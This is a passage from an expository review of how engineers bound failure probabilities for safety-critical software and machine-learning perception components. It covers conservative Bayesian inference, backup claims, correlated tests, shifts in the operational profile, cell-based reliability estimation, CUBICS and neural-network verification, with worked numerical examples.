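With 90% confidence in perfection, about 390 failure-free demands are enough for an expected pfd of 10⁻⁴. Under Littlewood and Strigini's uniform prior, the expected pfd after n failure-free demands is about 1/n, so the same result takes about 10,000 demands, or about 25 times as many. Even with 90% confidence in perfection, testing to the aviation requirement is infeasible, because an expected failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 39 million failure-free hours, or about 4,500 years with one copy running continuously.

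Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed the use of this kind of prior to predict how long a system will keep working. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a continuously operating program has no faults, and it has run for n hours without failing. She wants to know the chance that it will run for another 10n. The most damaging place for the 5% doubt is now a failure rate of about 0.24/n per hour, or one failure in about 4n hours. Such a program has a 78% chance of surviving the first n hours but only a 7% chance of surviving all 11n. Her worst-case answer is

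(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.07) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 0.964

The observer with the uniform prior would put this chance at only 1 in 11. But nearly all of the assessor's 96.4% comes from her prior belief, held with 95% confidence, that the program has no faults. A program with no faults never fails, so her answer would have been at least 95% even without a test, and the n hours added 1.4 percentage points.

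This calculation underlies the account of aircraft certification in which experience with the first few aircraft supports the case for flying more. If 10,000 hours of flight testing reveal no failure, the first 100,000 hours in service have at least a 96.4% chance of being free of failures. Those hours then support a prediction about the next 1.1 million. The target behind the 10⁻⁹ requirement allowed all of an aircraft's systems together about 10⁻⁷ catastrophic failures per hour, or a 1% chance of failure in 100,000 hours. A chance of up to 3.6% from one program exceeds that. With 99% starting confidence, the chance would be about 0.7%.

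The number of people exposed also matters, because passengers on the earliest flights bear risk when there is less evidence of safety than later passengers will have. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose planning the roll-out to keep the total risk of a mishap acceptable, and extending it as safe operation builds confidence.

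### From one belief to many

After 2011, researchers solved several separate CBI problems, including some about road vehicles and about software that replaces an older version, and had to find the worst-case prior again for each one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, proved a general theorem that covers many of these cases. The assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of intervals and gives the probability that the pfd lies in each. The theorem then gives the smallest possible probability that the software will handle the next m demands correctly, given that it has handled k correctly and failed on r.

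When there have been no failures, the worst-case prior puts all the probability in each interval at the point closest to a single most damaging pfd. That point is the upper end of intervals below this pfd and the lower end of intervals above it. A computer can find the most damaging pfd by repeatedly correcting an initial guess. As the assessor specifies finer intervals, the answer approaches the one that ordinary Bayesian inference would give with her full prior.

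The difference between the two answers can be large. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who uses the whole uniform prior with one who uses only the probabilities it assigns to three ranges of pfd: below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. To be 99% confident that the software will handle the next 46 demands, the first assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands and the second needs 46,861. The first needs about 42,000 fewer because she relies on the exact shape of the uniform distribution, which she probably could not defend.

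A single failure changes the calculation much more, because it rules out the possibility that the software is free of faults. If the assessor was 90% confident of that and said nothing about the other 10%, her worst-case chance of future success drops to zero, even after a million successes, because nothing she said excludes software that fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad accept that zero looks too conservative, but reply that it correctly reflects how little she was willing to assert. To avoid it, she must have assigned some probability beforehand to pfds above zero but well below one.

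Salako and Muhammad also recall a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about testing after a repair. It is usually more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the test from zero. Suppose the software fails on demand 2,000 of the test that needed 4,602. Restarting brings the total to 6,602 demands, while keeping the record requires 9,229. Neither method covers a repair that makes the software worse.

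The worst-case approach can also cover doubt about the record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an assessor who is unsure which kinds of failure occurred, and uses the lowest confidence that any of the possibilities would give.

### Backup claims

Before a system has much of a record, the quickest way to improve the bound is to say something about what happens if the main claim is wrong. Suppose the main claim is a pfd of 10⁻⁷, with 90% confidence. If the system might always fail when that claim is false, the initial bound is 0.1. If the assessor can add "otherwise, the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴", the bound becomes

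0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵

Strigini calls the addition a backup claim. Without it, the system would need about 3,900 failure-free demands to reach the same bound. The benefit is temporary, because after about 10,000 successes a flaw with a failure probability above 10⁻⁴ would raise the bound less than a smaller flaw would. A stronger main claim, by contrast, hardly changes the initial bound but lowers the level that the bound eventually approaches.

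Strigini notes that safety analyses often already contain material for backup claims, such as facts that would support a modest bound if the main argument failed. This material would be unnecessary if the main argument were certainly right, yet regulators like to see it. The total-probability formula explains why. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) argues that evidence for even a modest level of safety can improve the bounds assessors claim during early operation.

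The backup claim needs very strong support. In the example, the assessor is certain of it. If she is only 99% confident in it and has no other limit on the pfd, the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. She would need 99.99% confidence to keep the bound near 2 × 10⁻⁵. A chain of claims is easier to defend. She could have 99% confidence in the backup claim of 10⁻⁴ and be certain only that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻², which also gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

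Backup claims also have to remain true despite whatever made the main claim false. If both arguments depend on the same simulator, an error in the simulator could invalidate both.

### When one success makes the next more likely

The calculations so far assume that the demands are independent. A pedestrian detector that handles one crossing on a dry afternoon will probably handle the next one that afternoon, so a long run of successes may provide less evidence than it would if the demands were independent.

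Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this assumption without having to reject it. They use a model with two unknown quantities: the pfd, x, and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

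If λ equals x, the demands are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is greater than x, failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case where λ is one, the chance of passing every test is 1 − x. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system with a required pfd of 10⁻⁴. Three assessors each have an expected pfd of 10⁻⁴, but they start with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets the requirement. If demands are independent, 20,000 successes raise the second assessor's confidence to 95%, and it approaches 100% as successes continue. Salako and Zhao then give each assessor two small doubts, a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. Worst-case confidence at first rises almost as fast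 as before, but then peaks and falls towards zero as successes accumulate.

The fall happens because none of the three assessors allows for a system without faults. If demands are independent, even a very good system will eventually fail, so a very long run of successes is improbable. As the run grows, strong clustering becomes the only explanation left, and the worst-case prior associates clustering with pfds above 10⁻⁴. Negative correlation makes no visible difference, because it makes long runs of success less likely.

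A starting belief in freedom from faults prevents the collapse. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the system has no faults and assigns 5% probability to its having a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ and strongly clustered results. If the test never produces a failure, her worst-case confidence levels off at about 94.7%, so more tests of the same kind would not get her to 95%. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results in which confidence in freedom from faults brings the independent and correlated analyses much closer together.

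In the extreme case of the model, a run that begins with a success never contains a failure, so the next demand is safe even though confidence in the pfd has fallen to zero. The pfd describes what would happen if the sequence started again, perhaps in different weather or on another route. The result is therefore a reason for caution about extending a record to new conditions. Salako and Zhao suggest looking for reasons why a bad system could pass, such as tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures.

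The model still assumes the same dependence between every pair of neighbouring demands, so it cannot represent seasonal bad weather or a software update. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extends the analysis to tests with failures. The worst-case prior then depends on whether any of the failures are consecutive.

### A prior that nobody believes

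Salako and Muhammad agree that the worst-case prior is not the assessor's belief. Under this prior, the program either has no faults or has a pfd of exactly 1.04/n, which no engineer believes. The prior also depends on n, the length of the test, which is odd for a prior. The assessor's beliefs are the constraints on which priors are allowed, such as "90% confident of no faults", and these do not change with n. The worst-case prior only gives the least favourable answer consistent with them. Similarly, a structural engineer can check a bridge against the most damaging arrangement of lorries without believing that they will ever stand that way.

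A less obvious danger is that conservatism depends on the question. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident of no faults and has seen 10,000 failure-free demands:

| Question | Most damaging pfd for the other 10% | Worst-case answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a failure on the next demand? | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | At most 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| How likely are 100,000 more demands without a failure? | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 92.7% |
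| How likely is it that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴? | Just above 10⁻⁴ | At least 96.1% |

If the assessor reused the prior from the first row to answer the second question, she would get 96.2% instead of 92.7%, and so would report about half the true worst-case chance of a failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that this mistake always makes the result too optimistic, because another allowed prior gives a worse answer. An assessor therefore has to decide which question she is answering before she calls any prior conservative.

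### Where the starting confidence comes from

CBI limits the effect of beliefs that the assessor cannot justify, but it takes her stated beliefs as given. If she states 90% confidence when the evidence supports only 50%, she will calculate that she needs about 390 failure-free demands to support an expected pfd of 10⁻⁴, when she needs about 2,800.

In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby says that the model needs more than 90% confidence in the absence of faults, and expects the assurance case to provide it. He also asks how to attach a probability to confidence in such a case. The choice of combination rule could turn the same three judgements into a doubt of 0.3% or 45%. If these were doubts about freedom from faults, the test for an expected pfd of 10⁻⁴ would take 11 demands with the lower doubt and about 2,400 with the higher.

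A better source would be the record of earlier safety claims. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often approved claims have been wrong, and how badly. In aviation, they could start with airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft that regulators have already approved. Strigini has promised a report on these directives. A directive shows that someone found a dangerous flaw, but not necessarily how often the flaw would have caused an accident, so counting directives would be more informative about P(ok) than about R(not ok).

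Evidence for complete freedom from faults is harder to obtain. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a development method by its track record, eight successes in eight projects would justify 90% confidence in the next project, and 95% confidence would require eighteen out of eighteen. But each success would have to be a program without faults, and a lack of failures so far does not confirm that. Rushby and colleagues face the same obstacle in their proposal to test the theory by experiment, because good safety-critical software is not expected to reveal faults after development. For an ML component, it is also unclear whether any prior confidence in freedom from faults could be justified, because its developers normally know that it makes mistakes.

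## Defining and estimating the failure probability of a machine-learning component

Developers cannot argue that their detector is free of faults, so they have to estimate how often it fails. That rate depends on where people use it. The same detector might miss one pedestrian in 100,000 in a sunny town and one in 1,000 in a foggy town.

### A weighted average over situations

The failure probability is therefore an average over the operational profile. For each situation, the assessor multiplies the share of demands that occur in it by the detector's chance of failing there, and she adds up the results. With invented figures:

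| Situation | Share of demands | Chance of failure | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 97% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rain at night | 2.9% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.29 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fog at dusk | 0.1% | 10⁻² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All demands | 100% | | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Fog at dusk accounts for one demand in a thousand but 44% of the failures. Reducing the detector's failure probability tenfold in fog would prevent slightly more failures than doing the same in good light.

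A test on 30,000 demands drawn at random from this profile would include about 30 in fog, and the detector would have a 74% chance of handling all of them. The test would still give a valid bound on the overall pfd, but it would reveal little about the detector's performance in fog.

When the target is one failure in a billion demands, the failure probability depends mostly on situations that nobody has seen. Any situation in which the detector always fails must be rarer than one demand in a billion. One that arises once in a million demands would exceed the target a thousandfold, yet a test of 30,000 demands has only a 3% chance of including it. Even if each such situation arose only once in ten billion demands, a thousand different ones would together cause failures at a hundred times the permitted rate.

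### One image or one pedestrian

A failure probability also needs a unit. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the probability of misclassification per random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here Op(x) is the probability density of x as the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. The formula is the same weighted average, with each possible input treated as its own situation. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines a network's error in the same way and treats it as the network's pfd.

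Each input from a camera is one image, but a demand on the brakes spans many images. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for two seconds, or 20 images, and the detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. If whatever hid her in one image hid her in all of them, the chance would be 10%. The miss rate per image is the same in both cases, so we can infer little from it beyond an upper limit on the chance of missing her in every image.

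Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by counting one image per object, taken at the object's "birth", when it first covers enough pixels, which makes it more plausible that successive inputs are independent. But if the detector misses the pedestrian at birth and finds her a tenth of a second later, that counts as a failure, although the car would probably stop in time, while finding her at birth and then losing her counts as a success. They treat timing, tracking and locating the object as separate claims, which they leave for future work.

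### Estimating the rate cell by cell

The reliability assessment model that Dong and colleagues propose estimates λ by testing the component on many small variations of known examples. It gives more weight to the examples that are more typical of real use. They demonstrate it on a problem set by the train maker Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier has to label points in a square. If the points represented traffic lights, labelling a red one green would be the dangerous mistake. The procedure has four steps:

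1. Divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same true label. From the distances between points with different labels, Dong and colleagues estimated a safe size of 0.004013. They chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the chance that the next input falls in each cell. A standard method, kernel density estimation, replaces every recorded point with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, is the cell's weight.
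3. Estimate the chance of a mistake in each cell by classifying random points from it and counting the wrong answers. If the cell contains recorded points, they supply the true label. If it contains none, the classifier's own majority answer counts as the truth. If it contains points with different labels, the model assumes that the classifier always fails there.
4. Multiply each cell's weight by its failure rate and add up the products.

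Every weight wᵢ and failure rate λᵢ is an estimate with a variance, written V. If they are independent, the variance of the total is the sum over all cells of

λᵢ² V(wᵢ) + wᵢ² V(λᵢ) + V(wᵢ) V(λᵢ)

For 97.5% confidence, the upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this sum.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two more sets of points, one sparse and one dense:

| Dataset | Errors on the test set | Estimated λ | Published 97.5% bound |
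|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The published bounds are very close to the estimates, probably because of a mistake. They match the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance, when it should be 1.96 times the standard deviation. For the Siemens problem, the published variance is 0.000004, which gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.88%. Either the figures given as variances are really standard deviations, or the bounds are too low.

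The gap between the estimates and the test errors is more serious. If the test points come from the operational profile, as the model assumes, the share that the classifier gets wrong is already an unbiased estimate of λ. Yet the model's estimate is lower by a factor of 3.7 for the Siemens problem, 9.7 for the sparse points and 1.5 for the dense ones. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the classifiers are robust, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change the answer, but the rule for empty cells could produce the same pattern. In an empty cell, the model compares the classifier's answers with their own majority, so it counts a wrong answer given throughout the cell as correct. The gap is also largest for the sparse points, which leave more cells empty.

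### Images and vehicles

An image of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours contains 196,608 numbers, far too many to divide the space of possible images into a grid of cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a second neural network, and use these to estimate how typical the image is. They then test small random changes to a sample of images and take a weighted average of the failure rates.

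They applied this to two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each, they trained one network normally and another adversarially, which means on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes:

| Network | Errors on the test set | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
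| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the CIFAR-10 network's test error but cut the failure probability estimated by the reliability model to a third. The two measures differ because the reliability model changes every pixel at random by up to a tenth of its range, and cameras seldom produce such noise. Test error is therefore the better predictor of mistakes on ordinary photographs.

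The vehicle studies found a similar conflict between accuracy and robustness. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Dong and colleagues measured the vehicle's detector by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but it also lowered the score on test images from 0.917 to 0.854, and the score for the docking cage from 0.911 to 0.715. On a real ground robot that reads five traffic signs, adversarial training lowered the score from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for the one-way sign from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues warn that, for this robot, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in robustness.

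In the underwater study, they also traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it was inspecting. They wanted to base the tolerable failure rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they expected data on how often people make such mistakes to be scarce, so they urged the industry to start collecting it.

The method rests on seven assumptions, shown here with invented examples of how each could fail for a pedestrian detector:

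| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Images with different true labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data show how far | A new statue looks more like a person than any earlier one did |
| The data come from the operational profile | The developers collected equal numbers of day and night scenes |
| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same true label | The estimated distance was too large, and one cell contains people and statues |
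| The network beats random guessing in every cell | It always mistakes people in wheelchairs for bicycles |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Evening light changes neighbouring pixels together |
| Cell weights and failure rates are independent | The same few foggy images determine both |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of which cells to test | The compressed images give a poor idea of how common fog is |

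Dong and colleagues discuss these weaknesses and admit that the independence assumption is hard to justify. They consider the problem with the operational profile manageable, since developers can estimate the profile from unlabelled recorded images. They also doubt that any method with weaker assumptions could be equally rigorous. Ordinary random testing is arguably an exception, since it makes no assumption about distances between images, but it needs a great many labelled examples when failures are rare.

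### Robustness as a starting belief

The 2020 framework by Zhao and colleagues uses evidence about robustness more cautiously, to justify a prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference rather than to calculate the failure probability.

They illustrate this with inputs along a line. A verification tool proves that the network gives the same answer everywhere within a fixed distance of each known example. If these proven stretches cover all but a fraction ε of the line, every input is equally likely, and the known examples are classified correctly, then the network's pfd is at most ε. But the tool may have a bug, or an input near a known example may have a different true label, so the assessor states only that she has confidence θ in the bound.

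Suppose the proofs cover 99% of the car's operational profile and the assessor is 90% confident in them. Before operation, her bound on the probability of failure on the next demand is 0.109. Failure-free demands will lower this bound, but never below 0.01. To support a bound of 10⁻⁴, the proofs would have to cover at least 99.99% of the operational profile.

Zhao and colleagues also look for an equivalent of the belief that conventional software has no faults. They divide a network's error into three parts:

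- Bayes error is the error that no classifier could avoid, for instance because one person labels a blurred shape as a pedestrian and another labels it as a post.
- Approximation error is the extra error of the best network that the chosen design allows.
- Estimation error is the further shortfall of the network that training actually produced.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could aim to reduce the approximation and estimation errors to zero, and that an assessor could have some confidence that they had succeeded. The assessor's prior belief would then be concentrated at the Bayes error instead of at a pfd of zero. In support, they cite research on whether training can find the best possible network. But zero estimation error requires the network that performs best on the road, which may not be the one that best fits the training images. Zhao and colleagues themselves regard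 linking most development activities to a numerical error bound as an open problem. They also describe changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for any argument from past use.

### When the real mix differs from the tested one

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out how much such a change can matter. They consider a system that faces several classes of demand and has passed nᵢ tests in class i without a failure. If its unknown pfd in that class is qᵢ, its chance of passing every test is at most

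e^(−Σ qᵢnᵢ)

At 95% confidence, the tests leave only combinations of pfds in which Σ qᵢnᵢ is at most about 3. The pfd in real use is Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of real demands in class i. It is highest if all the failures occur in the class with the most real demands per test, so the bound is

3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

If the tests match real use, the bound is 3/n for n tests. Otherwise, it is multiplied by the largest ratio of any class's frequency in use to its frequency in the tests.

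In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. The upper bound on its failure probability is 0.001. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 0.051, or 0.040 by an exact calculation. Another 300 tests on that class, 10% more testing, would have kept the bound to 0.0022. With 300 more tests on every class, the original bound would still hold after any shift of this size.

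The braking car's 30,000 demands included 30 in fog. If the share of fog rises from 0.1% to 1%, the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, although the detector's pfd in the earlier example would rise only fivefold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. An extra 270 tests in fog would have prevented the increase in the bound, so protecting against a change in the mix takes few extra tests if the makers know which situation might become more common. For a situation they did not test at all, the bound has to include that situation's full share of demands, as if the system always failed there.

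### Inputs outside the scope and wrong labels

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies this worst case to everything outside a component's intended scope. Carmakers call the intended scope of a whole vehicle its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which they design and permit it to operate.

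Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning, and the assessor wants 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149. But a driver may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If p(out) is the share of use outside the scope and p(test) is the bound from testing, the total is at most

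p(test) × (1 − p(out)) + p(out)

The formula has the same form as the one that adds doubt about an argument to the risk, and the second term again sets a minimum. Kläs and colleagues would estimate p(out) from fleet records and expert judgement, and increase it with time since the test.

Their argument also accounts for wrong labels in the test data. People tend to mislabel images that are also hard for the component, so a wrong label can hide a failure. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a failure, which is the worst case, and add the share of wrong labels to the failure rate. If they assume that 0.1% of the labels are wrong, they can permit fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149.

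Checks that run while the car is driving work in the opposite direction. In the example, one check catches at least 30% of the component's failures, and a satellite position check catches about half of the use outside the scope. The failure rate that testing must demonstrate changes as follows:

| What the argument takes into account | With perfect labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
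| Also 0.05% of use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also the check for failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also the position check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Kläs and colleagues include the position check in the calculation because its effect is easy to estimate. They recommend using more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but advise against including them in the calculation because developers have no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs on which to test the detectors.

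These figures are manageable because the target, 0.2%, is lenient. By contrast, the pedestrian detector in the small safety case is allowed to fail on at most 9 demands in 100,000. If 0.1% of the labels were wrong, the bound on its failure probability would be more than ten times too high even if the detector passed every test. To show with 95% confidence that at most one label in 100,000 is wrong, somebody would have to recheck about 300,000 randomly chosen labels and find no errors, and the rechecking would have to be reliable.

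### Updating the estimate for each situation

A bound from pre-launch testing becomes less relevant as the car meets new conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation and updates it from data collected in use. The component can run in shadow mode, processing real images without controlling the car.

Engineers divide the ODD into combinations of conditions, such as fog at dusk or rain at night. For each combination, CUBICS counts successes and failures and converts them into a subjective-logic opinion, with values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), and the expected success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). When the conditions are uncertain, CUBICS divides each outcome among the possible combinations according to their probabilities. For example, if a failure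 occurs when the probability of fog is 80% and that of clear weather is 20%, CUBICS adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to that for clear weather. It then weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs to get an overall figure.

Herd and colleagues tried it with a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a large collection of labelled driving images:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
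|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

These are rates per labelled person in single images, including people who are far away or mostly hidden, so they do not mean that a car would hit a third of the pedestrians in its path. An average can hide poor performance in some conditions. The overall rate is almost the same as the rate on clear days, even though the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

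The fog result is worse than Herd and colleagues suggest. They put it among those that look adequate but are too uncertain, and propose restricting use in fog or testing more. If the 22 observations are independent, the detection rate in fog has a 95% probability of lying between 10% and 44%, well below the average. More data would make the estimate more precise, but the weakness is already apparent. The main reservation is that the observations may not be independent, because several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image.

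Rare situations matter more as the component improves. Fog at dawn or dusk contributed only 0.2% of the misses, because the detector also missed so many people in good conditions. If its developers reduced the failure rate everywhere else to 10⁻⁵ and left fog unchanged, the overall failure rate would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴, and nearly all of it would come from fog.

The separate estimates depend on correctly identifying the conditions in which each observation was made. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved evidence from clear days into the records for other conditions, and found that the estimates became more optimistic, particularly where data were scarce. They consider the method robust to moderate errors of this kind. But by their formula, misfiling 1% of the clear-day observations under fog would raise the expected detection rate in fog from 25% to 51%. It would also reduce the uncertainty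 from 0.083 to 0.03, making the less accurate estimate look more reliable.

Finer categories would separate more of the dangerous conditions, such as dark clothing at night, but would leave less data in each category. Twenty conditions with two values each produce more than a million combinations. BDD100K's validation images contain only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. For this combination, CUBICS gives an expected detection rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the estimate mostly reflects a lack of data. CUBICS gives no estimate for situations that the engineers did not define.

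CUBICS also assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, and it gives old observations the same weight as new ones. Suppose a detector failed on 1% of 10,000 demands, and then a change in headlamp design raised its failure rate to 5%. After another 1,000 demands, the combined estimate would still be only about 1.4%. Herd and colleagues suggest giving older evidence less weight in a future version. That would reveal such changes sooner, but it would also make very low failure rates harder to support. An assessor who trusts only the latest 30,000 demands cannot support a pfd below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, even if the detector never failed on any of them. To support a pfd of 10⁻⁹, she would need three billion failure-free demands, with no change in the detector or the streets that affected the failure rate during that period.

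## What can be known about a machine-learning component before it operates

Nobody can wait for three billion failure-free demands, so an assessor who wants to claim a very low failure rate for a detector needs strong confidence in it before it operates. For aircraft software, that confidence comes mainly from knowledge of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby, in the June 2025 revision of their report on dependability, argue that a learned component offers no equivalent. Their argument runs as follows:

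- Testing alone cannot support an ultra-high claim, so engineers must also understand nearly everything about how the component works and how it could fail.
- Developers arrive at a learned component's behaviour by experiment, on a limited set of examples, and the result is too opaque for anyone to understand in detail.
- Nobody can therefore justify the prior confidence in a learned component that knowledge of the design can justify in conventional software.

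In conventional development, engineers check that the specification meets the system's requirements and that the program meets the specification. They also check that any code not needed to meet a requirement, such as unused functions in a mathematics library, is harmless. They can do all this for the car's brake controller. But the detector has no full specification, and none of its individual weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be traced to a requirement.

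### How much to trust the component

Bloomfield and Rushby call their own approach the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the ML component as little as possible and surround it with other parts that limit the harm when it fails. They call the alternative, assuring the component itself, the trustworthiness perspective. Most safety cases fall between the two, depending on how much they rely on the component's own reliability. For example, a carmaker with a target of 9 misses in 100,000 demands might claim that the detector meets it alone, or assume that the detector misses one pedestrian in ten and rely on other equipment for the rest.

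The dependability perspective has a precedent in how engineers handle bought-in software of uncertain origin, which they also cannot inspect. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend aiming for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They say that people who try to make the component trustworthy often do not assess realistically what harm it could do and how much confidence they need in it as a result. But their approach cannot entirely avoid trusting ML, because equipment that checks a self-driving car usually has to detect the road too, and may need ML to do so.

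### Whether a strong claim needs understanding

Crash statistics show how often human drivers kill people, even though nobody can explain in detail how a driver recognises a pedestrian. A long enough record can therefore be used to estimate risk without that understanding. But a new component has no such record before it operates. Past drivers' records apply to new drivers only because people see and react in broadly similar ways. A new network may have much less in common with earlier ones, so their records may be weaker evidence of how it will perform.

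Aviation also casts some doubt on the first premise. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that engineers verify aircraft software against its safety requirements mostly by code review, static analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof, yet the software has a good safety record. They trace the failures that did occur to requirements that missed a hazard, such as the failure of a single sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, so aircraft makers evidently understood their programs better than the hazards those programs had to handle.

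So "near-complete understanding" may be too strict a condition. A weaker condition, that the assessor needs some reason for confidence beyond the test results, is harder to dispute. That reason could be, for example, a mathematical proof or a record of similar components. Bloomfield and Rushby are also more cautious when they discuss conservative Bayesian inference, writing only that it "can be difficult" to establish the prior confidence, because developers have limited control over what an ML system learns and little ability to inspect it.

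Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem of control with a system that makes decisions about people. If its developers remove race from the training data, the system may use a substitute, such as a postcode. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest assigning race at random during training instead. That would stop the system from relying on the race entry, but it could still use the postcode, so the developers' choice of data gives an assessor only a weak reason to believe that the bias has gone.

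### Difficult tasks and opaque components

Rueß and Burton distinguish difficulties caused by the task from those caused by the technique. Much of the difficulty of assuring a pedestrian detector would remain even if programmers wrote it by hand. A reviewer could read every line of the code, but she would still have no complete description of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

Other networks weaken the second premise because they have only a few inputs and a task that engineers can partly describe in rules. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid hitting another. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft. Engineers can state, for instance, that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Software can then check every combination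 of inputs the rule covers, even though nobody can say what the individual neurons do.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification attempts to prove that a neural network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region. If the property is false, the verification tool may find a counterexample, an input that violates it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property. A network is locally robust at a correctly labelled image if it gives the same label to every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount, usually set as a limit on the change in each pixel.

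Tools cannot try every such image, so most calculate limits on what each layer of the network can produce. Suppose two inputs can each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes their sum and their difference. Each result lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds the two results, the simplest method gives a range of −4 to 4. But the sum plus the difference is twice the first input, so the true range is −2 to 2. These overestimates grow from layer to layer until the limits are too wide to prove anything.

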